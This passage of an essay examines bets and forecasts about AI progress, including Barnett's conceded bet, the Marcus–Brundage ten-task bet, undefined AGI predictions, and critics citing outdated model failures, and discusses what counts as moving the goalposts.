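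They were right to concede. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and two systems reached the olympiad gold standard in July 2025, before the deadline. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the olympiad result revealed little, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had ever solved. Researchers would have learned more from an easier sixth problem, but the bet would have had the same outcome.

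The offer to bet was a poor test of the post it answered. An even bet is worth taking only if you think you have a better than 50% chance of winning, and the post gave dangerous AI only a 30% chance. One reader said he agreed with the post but would still refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the seven events in the bet were much easier than dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give those events a far higher one. He turned out to be right that they were easier, and he lost the bet.

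Before he conceded, Barnett called most of the items on his list badly chosen. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine methods, and he had since learned that wrong programs could pass the APPS tests. He still thought the dishwashing robot was a good test. Three years after the offer, neither the robot nor the nearly faultless Tesla had appeared. Barnett also moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. Some readers thought losing should have moved it to the late 2020s, but he answered that passing exams is much easier than transforming human life.

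Bets about catastrophe have a further difficulty, because someone who expects the world to end has no use for winnings afterwards. In a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Caplan therefore paid first, and Yudkowsky must pay him if the world is still here on 1 January 2030.

### Marcus against Brundage

The best-known bet still running is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months before they signed it on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even if his probability of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The post warns readers not to infer Marcus's own confidence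 from these odds.

Ten separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. Success must be feasible at a modest cost, perhaps $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work per task, according to the post. A panel of judges has broad discretion over everything else. The terms left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

There have been two amendments. One requires the biographies and obituaries to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. The other makes the mathematics task easier by limiting it from any proof in the literature to proofs whose background theorems are already in formal libraries, or are within a set number of pages of them. A system must convert 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas.

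The evidence on the ten tasks is uneven, and much of it comes from tests that someone designed for another purpose.

| Task | Best evidence by autumn 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Models of mid-2025 often misdescribed even short clips | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | A novel fits easily into a leading model's input | Probably feasible |
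| Write obituaries with no invented facts | About 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on obscure subjects failed a source check, even with web search | Doubtful |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which has only simple turn-based games | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Invented cases still reach courts, but software can look up whether a case exists | Close |
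| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Astra completes about half of tasks that take people a week | Not met |
| Write Pulitzer-standard books | No accepted example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-standard screenplays | No accepted example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-standard discoveries with little human help | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the strongest candidate | For the judges |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | An OpenAI model translated the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours | Close |

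Another video game result, for Pokémon, appears in *Hurtling through 2026*. It required a model with no special training for the game and only general-purpose software around it. The game took about 50 hours, which is long for "minutes or hours".

On this evidence Brundage is likely to lose. He can miss two tasks and still win, but three look out of reach for now. If the books and the screenplays both fail, he needs all of the other eight. Even if each of those had a 90% chance and they were independent, he would win only 43% of the time. A model good enough for one task will probably be good at others, so the tasks aren't really independent and his chance is somewhat better than this calculation implies. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

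Marcus wrote at the end of 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the tasks "(or maybe any)". The gap between four and none shows how little anyone had tested them. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September 2026, Marcus (2026) still gave writing prize-worthy novels and not making things up as examples of what people can do and machines can't.

A win for Marcus would also be weaker evidence about general intelligence than a win for Brundage. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of it. But almost no human could write a Pulitzer-standard book, an Oscar-standard screenplay and a Nobel-standard paper. If a system did the other seven tasks perfectly but failed these three, Brundage would lose, even though the system would match competent adults and many experts.

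Another recent bet is on whether AI will bring extremely fast economic growth to the United States by the end of 2033. The official growth figures will settle it. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate. They have also agreed to count only humans in the population if the official statistics ever include AI systems. These terms leave judges almost nothing to decide and the bettors little to argue about, but the bet doesn't measure abilities that don't show up in growth.

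### How the definition sets the date

In October 2026 the State of AI team published nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is simply "AGI 2027". Because that prediction has no definition, Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it and compares it with two forecasts that have one.

| Forecaster | What must happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
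| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI can do an AI company's coding in place of people | 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

The 23 years between the first date and the last surely reflect some disagreement about progress, but the three groups are also predicting different events. A person could consistently believe all three forecasts if "AGI" in the first means something modest. The State of AI team says it grades a prediction on all its conditions rather than the easiest one. That is a good rule, but it can't be applied here because this prediction has no conditions.

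A forecast's criteria can also push its date later while models improve. Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test like those of the old Loebner Prize contest, do well on pronoun puzzles and the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. The median forecast has moved later even as benchmark scores have risen.

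When a forecasting question requires an AI to pass every test on a list, the forecast date can keep moving back simply because nobody is attempting one of the tests. The Loebner contest stopped running after 2019, and companies have little reason to send their best model through an old Atari game under the question's rules. If forecasters think there is a 20% chance each year that someone will run the remaining tests and pass them, the median forecast date is always about three years away, and it moves back a year with every year that nobody does. Readers who take that date as a measure of AI's abilities will think progress has slowed.

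### What counts as moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for a claim after seeing the result, without admitting that the claim met or missed the old standard. Refining a test is legitimate if the tester records the result on the old test, explains what that test failed to measure, and publishes the new one before anyone takes it.

ARC Prize has done this with each version of its puzzles. Marcus and Brundage did it when they softened the mathematics task, since they changed it openly and before any system had tried it. Barnett's case is less clear, because he called his events weak once he thought he would probably lose. But he conceded and paid, and he had already written in 2022 that there was "a huge gap" between beating a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He also expected a harder benchmark to replace each beaten one, ideally one closer to what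 people mean by general intelligence.

Marcus's new image prompts pass the same test because he conceded the bet, explained why five old prompts were too few, and put a date on his next prediction. The phrase "your last set of goalposts" in Alexander's post fits Vitor better than Marcus, and Vitor had agreed to the goalposts in writing.

LeCun has talked more about human-level intelligence since Davos, but that alone doesn't move the goalposts, because it is a separate claim. He would be moving them if people were still using language models in 2030 and he said the newer claim was what he had meant all along.

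### Looser definitions and later deadlines

Some defenders have redefined general intelligence in ways that make it easier to reach. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Lex Fridman that general intelligence had already arrived. His standard was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Few people who argued about general intelligence in 2022 would have accepted his standard, and many would have thought building a company like Nvidia was a more relevant test.

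In the same article, Greg Brockman of OpenAI says he is "basically 70 to 80% there". Nobody can check the claim, because he doesn't say what the percentage measures.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI used to mean flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that recent claims of success in *Nature* and elsewhere depend on replacing this meaning with benchmark scores or economically useful work. They are right that high scores on known tests would not have satisfied the older definitions. But those definitions had no pass mark, so nobody can use them to show that a system has failed either. The charge of moving the goalposts is fair only against people who have changed their own standard. OpenAI isn't doing so when it uses an economic definition now, because its charter already used one in 2018.

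On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning 2027. Marcus pointed out that this sounds much like Musk's 2024 forecast, which failed in 2025, and that Musk had pushed back the date without saying so. Marcus says he offered a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply.

### Out-of-date models

Critics make a related mistake when they present an old model's failure as a fact about current ones. The economist Gary Smith, who often writes about AI's blunders, published some good examples of mistakes by OpenAI's o1. In one, from the researcher Abhijit Mahabal, knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. This is the same game as ordinary chess, but o1 wrote that the change added "a fresh layer of complexity". Smith also asked whether it was better to rotate a noughts-and-crosses grid to the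 left or to the right. Rotating the grid makes no difference to the game, but o1 gave hundreds of words of advice.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discussed Smith's examples in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, and his readers tried them on newer models. One reported that a version of GPT-5.2 spotted the chess trick at once. Another found that Gemini 3's fast version failed but its reasoning version recognised the mistake. The puzzles and their answers were online by then, so the successes are weak evidence, but Smith's examples were no longer a guide to what the newest models would do.

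Gelman noticed that AI hype often follows the same course. A company claims that its system can do something it can't, and a year later a better system can, so the hype looks justified in hindsight. Companies shouldn't get credit for this, because the claim was false when they made it and customers may have paid for an ability the system didn't have. Critics who said the first system couldn't do it were still right, provided they specified which model they had tested and didn't claim that no later one would succeed.
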